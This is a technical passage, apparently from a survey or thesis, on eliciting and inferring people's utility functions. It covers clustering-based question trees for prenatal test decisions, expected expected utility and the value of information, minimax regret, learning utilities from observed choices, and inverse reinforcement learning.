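score(v) = Σ UL(u, v | h),

where u runs over the cluster. (The formula in the paper's running text has u and v the wrong way round, but the listing of the algorithm has them as here.)

In his lecture notes *2534 Lecture 3*, Craig Boutilier (2014) asks why a prototype is needed at all, and suggests directly choosing the strategy with the smallest total loss for the cluster. Suppose a cluster contains two women. Strategy A is worth 0.95 to the first and 0.75 to the second, B is worth 0.75 and 0.95, and C is worth 0.9 to both. Using either woman as the prototype leads to A or B, with a total loss of 0.2, whereas C has a total loss of only 0.1. No prototype would lead to C because it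 is neither woman's first choice. This didn't matter in the prenatal data, because the members of a cluster could share a strategy without loss, but it would matter wherever a cluster has to cover people who want different things.

### Choosing the questions

To assign a new patient to a cluster, Chajewska and colleagues trained a decision tree, a branching series of questions in which each answer determines the next. Finding the most similar woman in the database, as neighbour methods do with ratings, would have required the patient's full utility function, which the program was meant to avoid asking for.

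The tree contains two kinds of question. A preference split is a question about which of two outcomes the user prefers. A feature split is the yes-or-no form of the standard gamble, with the probability c fixed in advance. With 22 outcomes, there are 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 possible preference splits. For each outcome, the number of useful values of c is at most the number of utility functions in the database.

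To choose among them, the program measures how mixed a group of utility functions is by its entropy,

I = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of the group that belongs to cluster i. Entropy is zero when everyone belongs to the same cluster and highest when the clusters are equally represented. The gain from a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes. For eight women, four from each of two clusters, the entropy is 1 if we take logarithms to base 2. A question that divides them into two groups of four, each with three women from one cluster and one from the other, has a gain of 0.19. A question that separates out three women from the same cluster and leaves the other five together has a gain of 0.55, so the program would prefer it. It goes on dividing each group until all the functions in it belong to one cluster.

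The program also rejects a value of c if some woman in the database has a utility very close to it. If the cut-off were 0.975 and a patient's utility were about the same, she would find the question hard and her answer would be unreliable. Choosing cut-offs in the gaps between recorded utilities makes such cases rarer.

This procedure picks the best question at each step without looking ahead, because finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable. Trees built this way are unstable, so a small change in the data can produce quite different questions. Chajewska and colleagues hoped that clustering the functions first would help but had not studied this in depth.

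### The trial on 55 women's utility functions

Miriam Kuppermann, a researcher in San Francisco, had collected 70 utility functions for an earlier study. Fifteen had missing values, which left 55. Chajewska and colleagues ran the method for a teenager and for women of 25, 35 and 45, with an average history as a baseline.

Only four of the model's 18 strategies were best for anyone in the database, and they were the same four at every age. One suited women who were relatively untroubled by the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited women who were very averse to it. A third suited women who feared having a child with Down's syndrome and aborting a healthy fetus equally. The fourth suited a woman who was also very afraid of aborting a healthy fetus and who placed great value on knowing early. Chajewska and colleagues called these descriptions "very crude approximations",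 because women with the same best strategy sometimes had very different utility functions.

The number of women each strategy suited changed with age. Some women would have done best with the same strategy all their lives, and others needed a different one in every age group. The useful questions also changed with age. For teenagers, the most informative question was about having no test and then a child with Down's syndrome. That outcome is so improbable at their age that only an extreme view of it can justify departing from the usual advice to do nothing, and the tree includes questions about it with three different cut-offs. At 45, the useful questions were about abortion and miscarriage. The teenage tree needed at most six answers and the tree for age 45 at most five, compared with 22 numerical values in a full interview.

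To test the advice, the researchers built clusters and trees from part of the database and used them to advise the remaining women, whose full utility functions they knew. They measured error as the utility a woman lost by following the prototype's best strategy. The average error over 10,000 runs fell steadily as the training set grew. It was low for the three younger age groups but higher at age 45 and for the average history.

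Chajewska and colleagues suggested that the choice of strategy at age 45 is more sensitive to small changes in the utility function because both Down's syndrome and miscarriage are more probable at that age. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an error of 0.1 in its utility changes a strategy's expected utility by 0.0001. If the probability is 1 in 30, the same error changes it by about 0.003, which is more likely to put the wrong strategy first. The method therefore works worst for the patients for whom the tests matter most.

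They also found that more than four clusters worked better than four, even though there were only four strategies to recommend. The questions sort women by their utilities, so if one strategy suits two very different kinds of women, it may be easier to recognise each kind separately. With too many clusters the error rose again, because the tree was fitting peculiarities of a few women.

### Treating the patient as the prototype

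After the patient answers the last question, the program treats her as if she were the prototype of her cluster. It doesn't record how likely she is to belong to another cluster. Because the tree grows until every group is pure, its assignments look certain on the data used to build it, and a final group of two women counts as much as a group of twenty.

Whether ignoring the doubt about her cluster harms her depends on how much worse the recommended strategy would be for women in the other cluster. Suppose her answers leave a 70% chance that she belongs to the first cluster and a 30% chance that she belongs to the second. Strategy A is worth 0.95 to women in the first cluster and 0.80 to women in the second, while strategy B is worth 0.93 and 0.92. The program recommends A because it is best for her more probable cluster. But A's average value is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905, while B's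 is 0.927. If A were worth 0.90 to the second cluster, its average would be 0.935, and A would be the right recommendation despite the doubt. The program can't distinguish these two situations, or detect when one more question would settle which strategy to recommend.

A mistaken answer has a similar effect, because it sends the patient down the wrong branch and nothing later in the tree is designed to bring her back. It is hard to say how often people give mistaken answers. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, a paper first published in 2001, analysed answers from 38 students about 42 gambles over how long they would live. For each gamble, a student named the number of years for certain that would be as good as an even chance of a shorter or a longer life. Only three of the 38 gave answers that any single utility function could fit,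 even assuming only that a longer life is never worse. Those questions required exact numbers, so the result is little evidence of how reliably people answer yes or no. It is more worrying for the database, whose functions also came from numerical judgements. When a function is recorded as a list with just one value per outcome, there are few ways to tell whether the person would have contradicted herself if asked again.

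The reported errors are averages, and a low average is compatible with a large loss for a few patients. Chajewska and colleagues gave no bound on what an individual could lose, though they named it first among their plans for future work and sketched how to get one. Each answer confines the patient's utility function to one side of a flat boundary, so all the functions that fit her answers form a convex region with corners. For a fixed recommendation s, the loss is

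max over s′ of EU_u(s′ | h) − EU_u(s | h).

Every term in this expression is linear in u, so the loss is a maximum of linear functions. It is therefore highest at a corner of the region, and a program would only have to check the corners. Suppose a traveller's answers put her utility for Bangkok between 0.6 and 0.8, and the lottery is worth 0.7. The corners are then 0.6 and 0.8, and the loss from sending her to Bangkok is at most 0.1. When this maximum loss is too high, the program asks another question.

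I would not expect five or six answers to give a tight bound over 22 outcomes.

The utilities of many outcomes could still take any value from 0 to 1, so the bound would be loose unless those outcomes were improbable or common sense ruled out most of the values. Boutilier contrasts the method on this point with regret-based elicitation, which keeps every utility function that fits the answers and guarantees a limit on the loss. Chajewska and colleagues' 2000 program, which keeps probabilities over utility functions, needed fewer questions for a comparable or lower average loss.

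### Patients unlike the database

The method assumes that new patients' utility functions come from the same distribution as those in the database. Chajewska and Koller report that Kuppermann's volunteers came from a counselling session for women who had not yet decided whether to have a test or which one. That is a sensible sample if the program's users are also undecided. It probably under-represents women with firm views, and leaving out the 15 incomplete interviews may have excluded a particular kind of person too.

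The trial couldn't detect this kind of problem because the women used for training and testing came from the same database. If one of the other 14 strategies is best for a patient, the program will never recommend it, because every path through the tree ends at a woman in the database. The program also won't detect that the patient is unusual. Chajewska and Koller's later model, which estimates how common each utility function is, can flag an atypical patient so that the interviewer asks her more questions.

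Using the same functions for users of every age is also risky. Chajewska and Koller mention that people who have lived through an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A 45-year-old woman is more likely than a teenager to have had a miscarriage, so utility functions may differ systematically between age groups.

### Similar in taste or similar in what they need

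Collaborative filtering also assumes that a new user will resemble people already on record, but it measures resemblance differently. The correlation between two people's ratings depends on every film they have both rated, including those irrelevant to tonight's choice. Chajewska and colleagues ignored any difference between two women that wouldn't change the advice, and weighted the rest by how much worse off the wrong advice would leave them.

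*Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013; first published in 1998) defines the distance between two people as the probability that they would rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently. If one person's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 1/2 and 1, another's are 0, 2/3 and 1, and all lotteries over those outcomes are equally likely to be drawn, the distance is 1/9. Ha and Haddawy objected that distances between lists of utilities depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, whereas theirs depends only on the preferences. Ha and colleagues report that their measure gave more accurate film recommendations than correlation did.

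The objection also applies to utility loss. Averaging different women's losses makes sense only if their scales match, which here depends on presuming that death is equally bad for everyone. But a measure without a scale treats trivial and grave disagreements alike, and that seems the worse fault when a patient is choosing a test.

Measuring similarity by its effect on a decision also makes the clusters specific to that decision. If doctors introduced a safer test, or the patient wanted advice about something else, the program would have to form new clusters and choose new questions. For a decision with different outcomes, somebody would first have to interview another group of patients. A film site, by contrast, can use the same table of ratings to rank any film in it.

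## Treating the utility function as uncertain, and asking before acting

In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues published a second program for the same prenatal decisions, without prototypes. It kept a probability distribution over the patient's possible utility functions and recommended the strategy with the highest average utility over that distribution. It kept asking questions until the expected loss from stopping was low enough. For a single decision, averaging over every utility function a patient might have takes hardly any more work than using one.

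### One number per outcome

Take a user who is type A with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4. The system must choose one of three actions for her, and each action leads to a single certain outcome.

| Action | Worth to type A | Worth to type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A system that classifies her, as the 1998 program did, treats her as an A and picks action 1, which has an average value of 0.6. A system that averages over both types picks action 3, which is neither type's favourite but has a higher average value of 0.7.

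The last column gives each action's expected expected utility. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, takes his title from this quantity, which averages twice: over the outcomes an action may have, and over the utility functions the user may have. With P(u) for the probability of utility function u,

EEU(a) = Σ_u P(u) · Σ_o P(o | a) · u(o).

The probability of an outcome doesn't depend on which utility function is the user's, so we can do the two sums in the other order:

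EEU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) · ū(o), where ū(o) = Σ_u P(u) · u(o).

Here ū(o) is the mean utility of outcome o. The formula is the usual one for expected utility, with ū in place of the user's own utility function, so both ways of computing the average always lead to the same action. In the example, the mean utilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. No user has that utility function, but a system that stores only those three numbers makes the same choice as one that stores each type's probability and utility function.

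This made the 2000 program practical. It could put the mean utilities into the existing decision model and solve it once with standard methods to find the best strategy.

### When the mean is enough

A point estimate therefore does not leave the user worse off as long as it is the posterior mean, the candidate utility functions are on comparable scales, and the system has no chance to ask or learn anything before it finishes its work for her. None of these conditions is safe to assume.

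Many point estimates are not means. A classifier outputs the most probable type, and acting on it in the example leaves the user 0.1 worse off on average. Other programs average the wrong quantity. The film recommender that predicted a 3 for both a divisive film and a safe one had averaged ratings, and the utility of an average rating generally differs from the average utility. If it had converted each possible rating to a utility before averaging, one number per film would have been enough to choose between them.

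The mean utilities also don't show how much a question could help. If the system could find out the user's type for certain, it would choose action 1 for an A and action 2 for a B, and either user would get 1. The expected result would rise from 0.7 to 1.0, so the question is worth 0.3. In a population where everybody values the three outcomes at exactly 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the mean utilities and the best action would be the same, but the question would be worth nothing because there would be nothing to find out.

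The system can also learn about a user by acting instead of asking. Suppose it must act for the same user twice and can see after the first action whether she is pleased. Choosing action 3 both times gives her a total utility of 1.4. Choosing action 1 first gives her 0.6 on average, but her reaction reveals her type, so the second action is worth 1 and the expected total is 1.6. Action 1 is therefore the better first choice, even though action 3 is the best choice for a single decision.

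The derivation also requires that an action's chances of leading to each outcome don't depend on what the user wants. That is reasonable for a medical test but false for an action that lets her choose. If the system lets her pick between the outcomes of actions 1 and 2, an A will pick the first and a B the second, and both get a utility of 1. A program that uses only the mean utilities and the 60% rate at which users pick the first outcome would value the offer at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and wrongly choose action 3.

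### Learning the probabilities from other people

The 0.6 and the 0.4 have to come from somewhere. Chajewska and Koller estimated such probabilities from a database of earlier people's utility functions. They assumed that the population contains several types, and that the utility function of a woman of a given type has the form

u(o) = Σ_j w_j · h_j(o) + error.

Each h_j is a fixed function of a few attributes of the outcome, such as whether the woman lost the pregnancy and whether she can conceive again. The weights w_j differ from woman to woman, and within a type they follow a multivariate normal distribution, a many-dimensional bell curve that also describes which weights tend to rise and fall together.

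Several parts of the sum may share an attribute, so the model can still link the value of a future pregnancy to how the present one ends. Even with this sharing, a decomposition can need far fewer numbers than the full model. The full prenatal model has five attributes and 108 combinations of their values, and Chajewska and colleagues give an example of a decomposition that needs only 27 numbers.

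Nobody had recorded which type each woman belonged to, or how many types there were. Chajewska and Koller's program estimates the types with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It starts from a guess about the types and computes the probability that each woman belongs to each one. It then re-estimates each type's averages and correlations, weighting each woman by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The program can give a woman a 70% probability of being one type and 30% of being another, whereas the 1998 method assigned her to a single cluster. A separate search tries different ways of splitting the utility function into parts and scores each by how well it accounts for the data.

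The data came from 51 of Kuppermann's volunteers who completed the whole interview. It covered 22 outcomes twice, once by standard gamble and once on a visual analogue scale, where people mark how good an outcome is on a line. The two methods are known to give very different values, so Chajewska and Koller treated the answers as two separate databases. A prior learned from one of them describes how people answer that kind of question, and a system that asks a different kind would need a different prior.

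For both databases, the best model had three types that split their utility functions differently. It linked a woman's feelings about losing the pregnancy to her feelings about Down's syndrome and about future pregnancies. Chajewska and Koller found these links intuitive but warned that the database was too small to reveal the true structure. Their tests on artificial data support the warning. When they generated utility functions from two types and sampled 10 to 100 people, the program always found one type with no structure and one with a plain sum, whatever the true structure was. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to recover the correct structure or one very close to it.

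A rough prior can still be useful for correcting noisy answers. If the average utility of an outcome in the population is 0.5 and a woman says 0.9, the best estimate lies between the two. If her answers vary about as much as utilities do across the population, the estimate is 0.7. On artificial data, estimates corrected this way were closer to the true weights than those fitted to the answers alone. But the correction works against someone whose values really are unusual, because it pulls her estimate towards the average too.

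### The value of a question

With a prior in place, the program of 2000 repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy for the current mean utilities.
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending that strategy now, and stop if the loss is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution with the answer.

The questions are yes-or-no standard gambles, as in the 1998 method. The value of information is the expected result after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting now:

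VOI = P(yes) · EEU(best action after yes) + P(no) · EEU(best action after no) − EEU(best action now).

The value of asking a question can't be negative, because the system is free to ignore the answer. It is zero if the system would do the same thing after either answer. In the example with types A and B, suppose the answer identifies the user's type correctly 80% of the time. The system should then follow the answer, which gives an expected result of 0.8, compared with 0.7 from action 3, so the question is worth 0.1. If the answer is right only 60% of the time, an A answer raises the probability of type A from 0.6 to 0.69. Action 1 is then worth 0.69, which is still less than the 0.7 from action 3. Action 3 is also best after a B answer, so the question is worth nothing, even though the answer provides some information about the user.

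The program therefore doesn't try to learn utilities for their own sake. The booking program from earlier had to choose between Bangkok and a lottery worth 0.6. Suppose it knows nothing about a new traveller's utility for Bangkok and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The mean is 0.5, so without asking, it would book the lottery. It could instead ask whether her utility for Bangkok is above some cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, she says yes 40% of the time, and her average utility for Bangkok is then 0.8. If she says no, the program books the lottery. The expected result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the question is worth 0.08. The program learns more about her utility with a cut-off of 0.5, which splits the possibilities evenly, but that question is worth only 0.075. A cut-off of 0.2 is worth nothing, because even after a yes, her average utility for Bangkok would be 0.6,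 the same as the lottery.

The best cut-off is the point where Bangkok and the lottery tie, and Chajewska and colleagues proved a similar result for the general case. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the expected utility of any fixed strategy is a straight-line function of one outcome's utility, so the best cut-off for that outcome must lie where two of these lines cross. When k strategies could be best for some value of the utility, the program needs to compare at most 2k − 1 cut-offs for that outcome, instead of infinitely many. The number k is never larger than the number of branching points and endpoints in the decision tree, which the program has to work through anyway to find the best strategy.

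Correlated utilities are harder to handle. For example, a woman's answer about one outcome involving Down's syndrome is probably evidence of how she views another. In that case, the program chooses questions using a multivariate normal approximation of the distribution, but it still uses the correct distribution to decide when to stop asking.

That decision rests on the expected loss,

expected loss = Σ_u P(u) · [EU_u(best action for u) − EU_u(recommended action)].

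The program estimates the expected loss by drawing many utility functions from the posterior, finding the best strategy for each one and averaging the losses. The expected loss is also the value of a perfect question. In the example, either type loses 0.3 under action 3, which equals the value of learning her type for certain. No question can be worth more than the expected loss, so a small expected loss is a good reason to stop asking. After the traveller answers the question with the cut-off at 0.6, the expected loss is zero because, although her utility for Bangkok could still be anywhere in a wide range, no value in that range would change the booking.

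### Results for 51 utility functions

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program by five-fold cross-validation on 51 of Kuppermann's utility functions. They divided the functions into five groups, estimated the prior from four, had the program advise the women in the fifth, and then rotated the groups. They repeated the test for every age, using all 51 functions each time. The first two ranges below show how the averages varied with age.

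| Result | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are few questions for a model with 108 outcomes. The 1998 method asked many more on the same problem and had an average loss between 0.03 and 0.04. The program usually overestimated the expected loss, so when it erred about stopping, it tended to ask extra questions rather than give advice too early.

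With the looser threshold, however, one woman lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. The program's stopping rule limits the average loss over the utility functions that its model allows. Someone whose values are improbable under the prior can lose far more than that average, even though the program's estimate of her loss is below the threshold when it stops.

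The questions were probably fairly easy to answer, because their cut-offs were usually well away from the woman's recorded utility. The average distance was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third. The program also tends to move from one outcome to another, whereas a traditional interview stays with one outcome until it finds the point of indifference. Moving between outcomes avoids a known problem with traditional interviews, where the final value depends on the order in which the interviewer varies the odds. But it may also make the questions harder to answer, since a second question about the same outcome is easier to think about than a question about a new one. Chajewska and colleagues noted that the program could subtract a penalty for this difficulty from the value of each question, but did not do so here.

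The test used recorded utility functions instead of live patients, so nobody got tired or misunderstood a question. The program treats each answer as certain, so one mistaken yes would permanently rule out the woman's true utility function. The reported results also use a prior with no correlations between outcomes, because 51 functions were too few to estimate them. A larger database might have reduced the number of questions further.

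### Planning several questions ahead

The program evaluates each question as if it were the last, because considering every possible sequence of later questions is intractable. This can make it undervalue asking. A question that identifies type A or B correctly 60% of the time is worth nothing alone. But if two such questions have independent errors and both point to type A, the probability of type A rises to 0.77. Action 1 then beats action 3, so asking both questions has some value.

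Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated the whole conversation as one problem of planning. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of someone who acts step by step without seeing the true state of the world. In Boutilier's version the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step the system either asks a question, which has a cost, or makes a decision, which ends the process. Answers can be wrong with known probabilities, so no single answer rules anything out. The value V of having the distribution P over utility functions is the larger of two quantities:

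- the expected expected utility of the best decision under P;
- the highest value, over all questions q, of −cost(q) + γ · Σ_r P(r | q) · V(P_r).

In the second line, r runs over the possible answers, P_r is the distribution after answer r, and γ (gamma) is a discount that makes later results count a little less. V appears on both sides of the definition, so the value of a question takes into account any questions the system could ask later.

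Boutilier constructed a case where this matters even if every answer is correct. Six outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities from 0.9 to 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities from 0 to 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one she loves. For each pair, one decision gives her a 50% chance of each outcome. A seventh decision guarantees a separate outcome that she values at 0.7 to 0.8.

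If we use the middle of each range, the safe decision is worth 0.75. Suppose the system asks about the first outcome and learns that she loves it. Two pairs remain possible. A gamble on one of them is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, an average of 0.725, so the safe decision is still the best. It is also the best if she says no. Any one question therefore has zero value on its own, and a system that looks only one question ahead recommends the safe decision without asking anything. But one more question after a yes would identify the pair, as would two more after a no. In Boutilier's example each question reduces utility by 0.02, so the system would lose at most 0.06 by asking and would gain 0.2.

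Here the stopping rule of the 2000 program would at least have calculated an expected loss of 0.2, so the program would have kept asking questions. But it would have had no basis for choosing one question over another.

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation because utilities and cut-offs can take any value within a range and V has no simple formula. Boutilier approximated V with quadratic functions, which took more than three hours on a desktop machine of the time for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. The system could do this work before interacting with any user, and then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The average error in the values was about 2.5%, enough that the system often got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense. Even looking one question ahead becomes too slow when there are millions of items to recommend. *Gradient-based Optimization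 for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) addresses this problem with optimisation methods from machine learning.

### What sets the scale

The averages in the example depend on putting both types on a scale from 0 to 1, which their preferences don't require. Doubling all of type A's utilities would leave A's choices between gambles unchanged, but it would change the best action from 3 to 1. An A would then value the three actions at 2, 0 and 1.4, so action 1's average would rise to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while action 3's would rise only to 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.12.

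Boutilier objected in his 2003 paper that decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive to how we represent each candidate function. Shifting the zero point doesn't affect the decision. If we add 5 to all of type A's utilities, every action's average rises by 0.6 × 5 = 3, so their order stays the same. But changing the unit can change the order, because the unit determines how much an A's gains count against a B's. No standard gamble could tell us how to weigh those gains, for the same reason that the travellers' gambles couldn't show which of them would enjoy Cardiff more.

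Boutilier looked to the axioms of decision theory for conditions under which averaging over the candidate utility functions gives sensible decisions. He had already noted in his 2002 paper that the average needs "calibration assumptions" about these functions, and had suggested that readers worried about this treat utility as expected money or some other common measure. Money gives every function the same unit, provided that a dollar matters equally to every type of user.

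Two reference outcomes can also put both types' utilities on a common scale. If both types agree that one outcome, "best", is at least as good as everything else, and that another, "worst", is at least as bad, a standard gamble can match any outcome to an equally good chance of getting "best" instead of "worst". If the utilities in the example came from such gambles, action 3 is as good as a 70% chance of "best" for either type. Action 1 is as good as "best" for an A and as bad as "worst" for a B. For a user of unknown type, action 1 amounts to a 60% chance of "best", and both types would prefer 70%. The average utility is then the probability of "best" in a lottery between "best" and "worst", and both types rank such lotteries the same way. The von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom lets us replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble.

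The argument still assumes that the "best" and "worst" outcomes are the same for both types of user, so that the difference between them counts equally for an A and a B. The prenatal programs make this assumption with death as the worst outcome and a healthy birth as the best, which seems tolerable.

It is much weaker when a system gives each person's favourite item a 1 and their least favourite a 0. In the example, an A's favourite is a B's least favourite, so the two types share no best or worst outcome. Normalising both functions then means guessing that the two types care equally about getting their way.

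### Regret instead of probabilities

A prior can also be wrong. Suppose the system's prior says that 75% of users are type A, when only 30% are. The system picks action 1 and calculates an average of 0.75, but the actual average is 0.3. The system's estimate of the expected loss doesn't reveal the problem, because it uses the same prior.

Minimax regret needs no prior. The system keeps a set of utility functions that the user might have, with no probabilities attached. The regret of an action under one of these functions is the utility loss it would cause if that function were the user's. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss over the whole set U:

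MR(a) = max over u in U of [EU_u(best action for u) − EU_u(a)].

The system chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, a type B user could lose the full 1 under action 1, and a type A user could lose the full 1 under action 2. Either type would lose 0.3 under action 3, so minimax regret selects it and guarantees that the user loses no more than 0.3.

Averaging chose the same action, but the two rules can select different ones. If 95% of users are type A, action 1 has an average of 0.95, and averaging selects it. Minimax regret still selects action 3 as long as type B is possible at all, which lowers the average by 0.25 to protect the other 5%. This seems a poor trade-off for a film, but some people would accept it for a medical decision.

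This approach also lets the system ask questions. Each answer removes some functions from the set, and the system keeps asking until the maximum regret is low enough. For the traveller whose utility for Bangkok could be anything from 0 to 1, the maximum regret is 0.4 for the lottery and 0.6 for Bangkok. A question with a cut-off of 0.8 guarantees a maximum regret of 0.2 or less. A cut-off of 0.6 reduces it to zero whatever she answers, so both approaches would ask her that question.

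*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) compares several rules for choosing such questions. For each rule, a program can find the best next standard gamble in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. One rule did considerably better than the others in experiments and is also proven to guarantee improvement. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies minimax regret to products with many possible configurations, where hard constraints determine which combinations of features can exist. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences Under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* also does without probabilities over utility functions. Its method asks questions while calculating a plan of several steps, working backwards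 from the last decision to the first.

These methods usually treat an answer as a hard constraint, so a mistaken answer can exclude the user's true utility function and make the guarantee false. The objection about scale also applies to regret, because regret compares one type's loss with another's. If we multiply type A's utilities by four, the maximum regret of action 3 rises from 0.3 to 1.2. Action 1 still has a maximum regret of 1, the loss to a type B user, so it becomes the recommended action.

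## Inferring utilities by watching behaviour

A system that asks questions can choose the ones most relevant to its decision, but it needs honest answers. A shopper may lack the patience to answer, and an opponent at cards has good reason to lie. A program can instead infer such people's utilities from what they do, but it then can't control which choices they face. A choice may also be part of a longer plan and make sense only given what the person intends to do next.

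### Decisions as constraints

Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, applied the idea of uncertain utilities to this kind of evidence. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, a student report from Aalborg University, describe the method and build on it. The program has a decision tree of the person's situation, including the probability she gives to each chance event. It assumes that she always takes the action with the highest expected utility. If she takes action a when she could have taken a′, then

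Σ P(o | a) · u(o) > Σ P(o | a′) · u(o),

where o runs over the outcomes. Since the program has the probabilities, this is a linear inequality in the utilities. Each observed decision adds more inequalities, and the utility functions that satisfy all of them form the feasible space, a region with flat sides like the ones that answers to standard gambles produce.

When the traveller in the earlier example books Bangkok instead of a lottery with a 0.6 chance of Cardiff, her utility for Bangkok must be above 0.6. A standard gamble at those odds would have shown the same thing, but a program that watches her choices doesn't choose the odds. If the only lotteries she turns down offer a 0.1 chance of Cardiff, the program can infer only that her utility for Bangkok is above 0.1.

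Many utility functions usually remain, so the 2001 method uses a prior to choose among them. Hansen and colleagues report that it takes this probability distribution as given and looks for a function in the feasible space with a high likelihood. Chajewska and Koller had already shown how to estimate such a distribution from a database. The program gets a posterior by restricting the prior to the feasible space and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to 1.

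Suppose all values from 0 to 1 were initially equally likely for Bangkok. After the traveller's first booking, all values from 0.6 to 1 are equally likely. The chance that she would take Bangkok over a lottery with a 0.7 chance of Cardiff is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If she next turns down Bangkok for a lottery with a 0.9 chance of Cardiff, the range shrinks to 0.6–0.9 and that chance falls to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

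Longer plans are harder, because the program may not have seen what the person would do later. Suppose she buys a flexible ticket that lets her choose between Lisbon and Prague on the day, when she could have had a ticket to Rome. The flexible ticket is worth the larger of u(Lisbon) and u(Prague), which is not a linear expression. Chajewska and colleagues replaced such expressions with upper and lower bounds. The upper bound treats each outcome as if she would later decide in whatever way makes that outcome most likely, which gives

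u(Lisbon) + u(Prague) > u(Rome).

This condition never excludes her true utility function, but it allows some that can't be hers. For example, utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 satisfy it, although someone with those utilities would have bought the ticket to Rome.

Hansen and colleagues suspected that this slack had made an earlier program of theirs less accurate. In their experiments, guessing the missing decisions from the observed ones predicted behaviour better and led to faster learning than loosening the inequalities. Their earlier program also used no prior. It chose the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the feasible space, which keeps the estimate away from every boundary but ignores what other people want.

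Both methods need the probabilities the person has in mind, which may not be the true ones. If the traveller turns down a lottery with a 0.9 chance of Cardiff because she believes the chance is 0.5, the program will infer that her utility for Bangkok is above 0.9, when her choice shows only that it is above 0.5. Both methods also require that the person not be running a similar program herself, since she and the program would then be predicting each other's predictions without end.

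### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose the traveller chooses Bangkok over a lottery with a 0.6 chance of Cardiff, and a month later chooses a lottery with a 0.4 chance of Cardiff over Bangkok. The first choice requires Bangkok's utility to be at least 0.6, and the second requires it to be at most 0.4. If we allow ties, and she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam, the only utility functions that fit both choices give all three cities the same number, and these predict nothing because they fit any behaviour.

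In *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) warned that existing methods might find only a trivial function of this kind, because people are rarely consistent. They treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. One of their two algorithms processes a batch of observations at once, while the other adapts as observations arrive, which suits people whose preferences change. In their tests, the algorithms moved towards the true function even with very few observations.

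A change of mind should be treated differently from a slip, though. Suppose the traveller chooses Bangkok eight times and then the lottery twice, at the same odds. If the variation is random error, all ten choices count, and they favour Bangkok by eight to two. If she has changed her mind, only the last two count, and they favour the lottery. Ten choices are too few to tell which has happened. Averaging over many choices also fails to remove errors that consistently lean in one direction, as many human errors do.

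### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists in reinforcement learning were working on the same problem at about the same time. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, which is defined by a function its designers supply. Designers often can't write down a suitable function for a task such as driving well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem, in which the program observes good behaviour and has to infer the reward function behind it.

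The setting is a Markov decision process, in which a person moves from state to state, her actions affect the chances of where she goes next, and each state s brings a reward R(s). She maximises the expected value of

R(s₀) + γ·R(s₁) + γ²·R(s₂) + …,

where γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. This sum plays the part of the utility of a whole sequence of events. Let V(s) be its expected value when she starts in state s and keeps to her usual behaviour. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for that behaviour to be optimal. In every state s, for her usual action a* and any alternative a,

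Σ P(s′ | s, a*) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where s′ runs over the states she might reach next. Her own action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

A constant reward always meets this condition. If every state brings a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, then every course of action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so both sides of the inequality equal 10 and whatever she does is optimal. This is the trivial utility function again. The first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms avoided it by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but the person's own reward function may not be the one with the widest margin.

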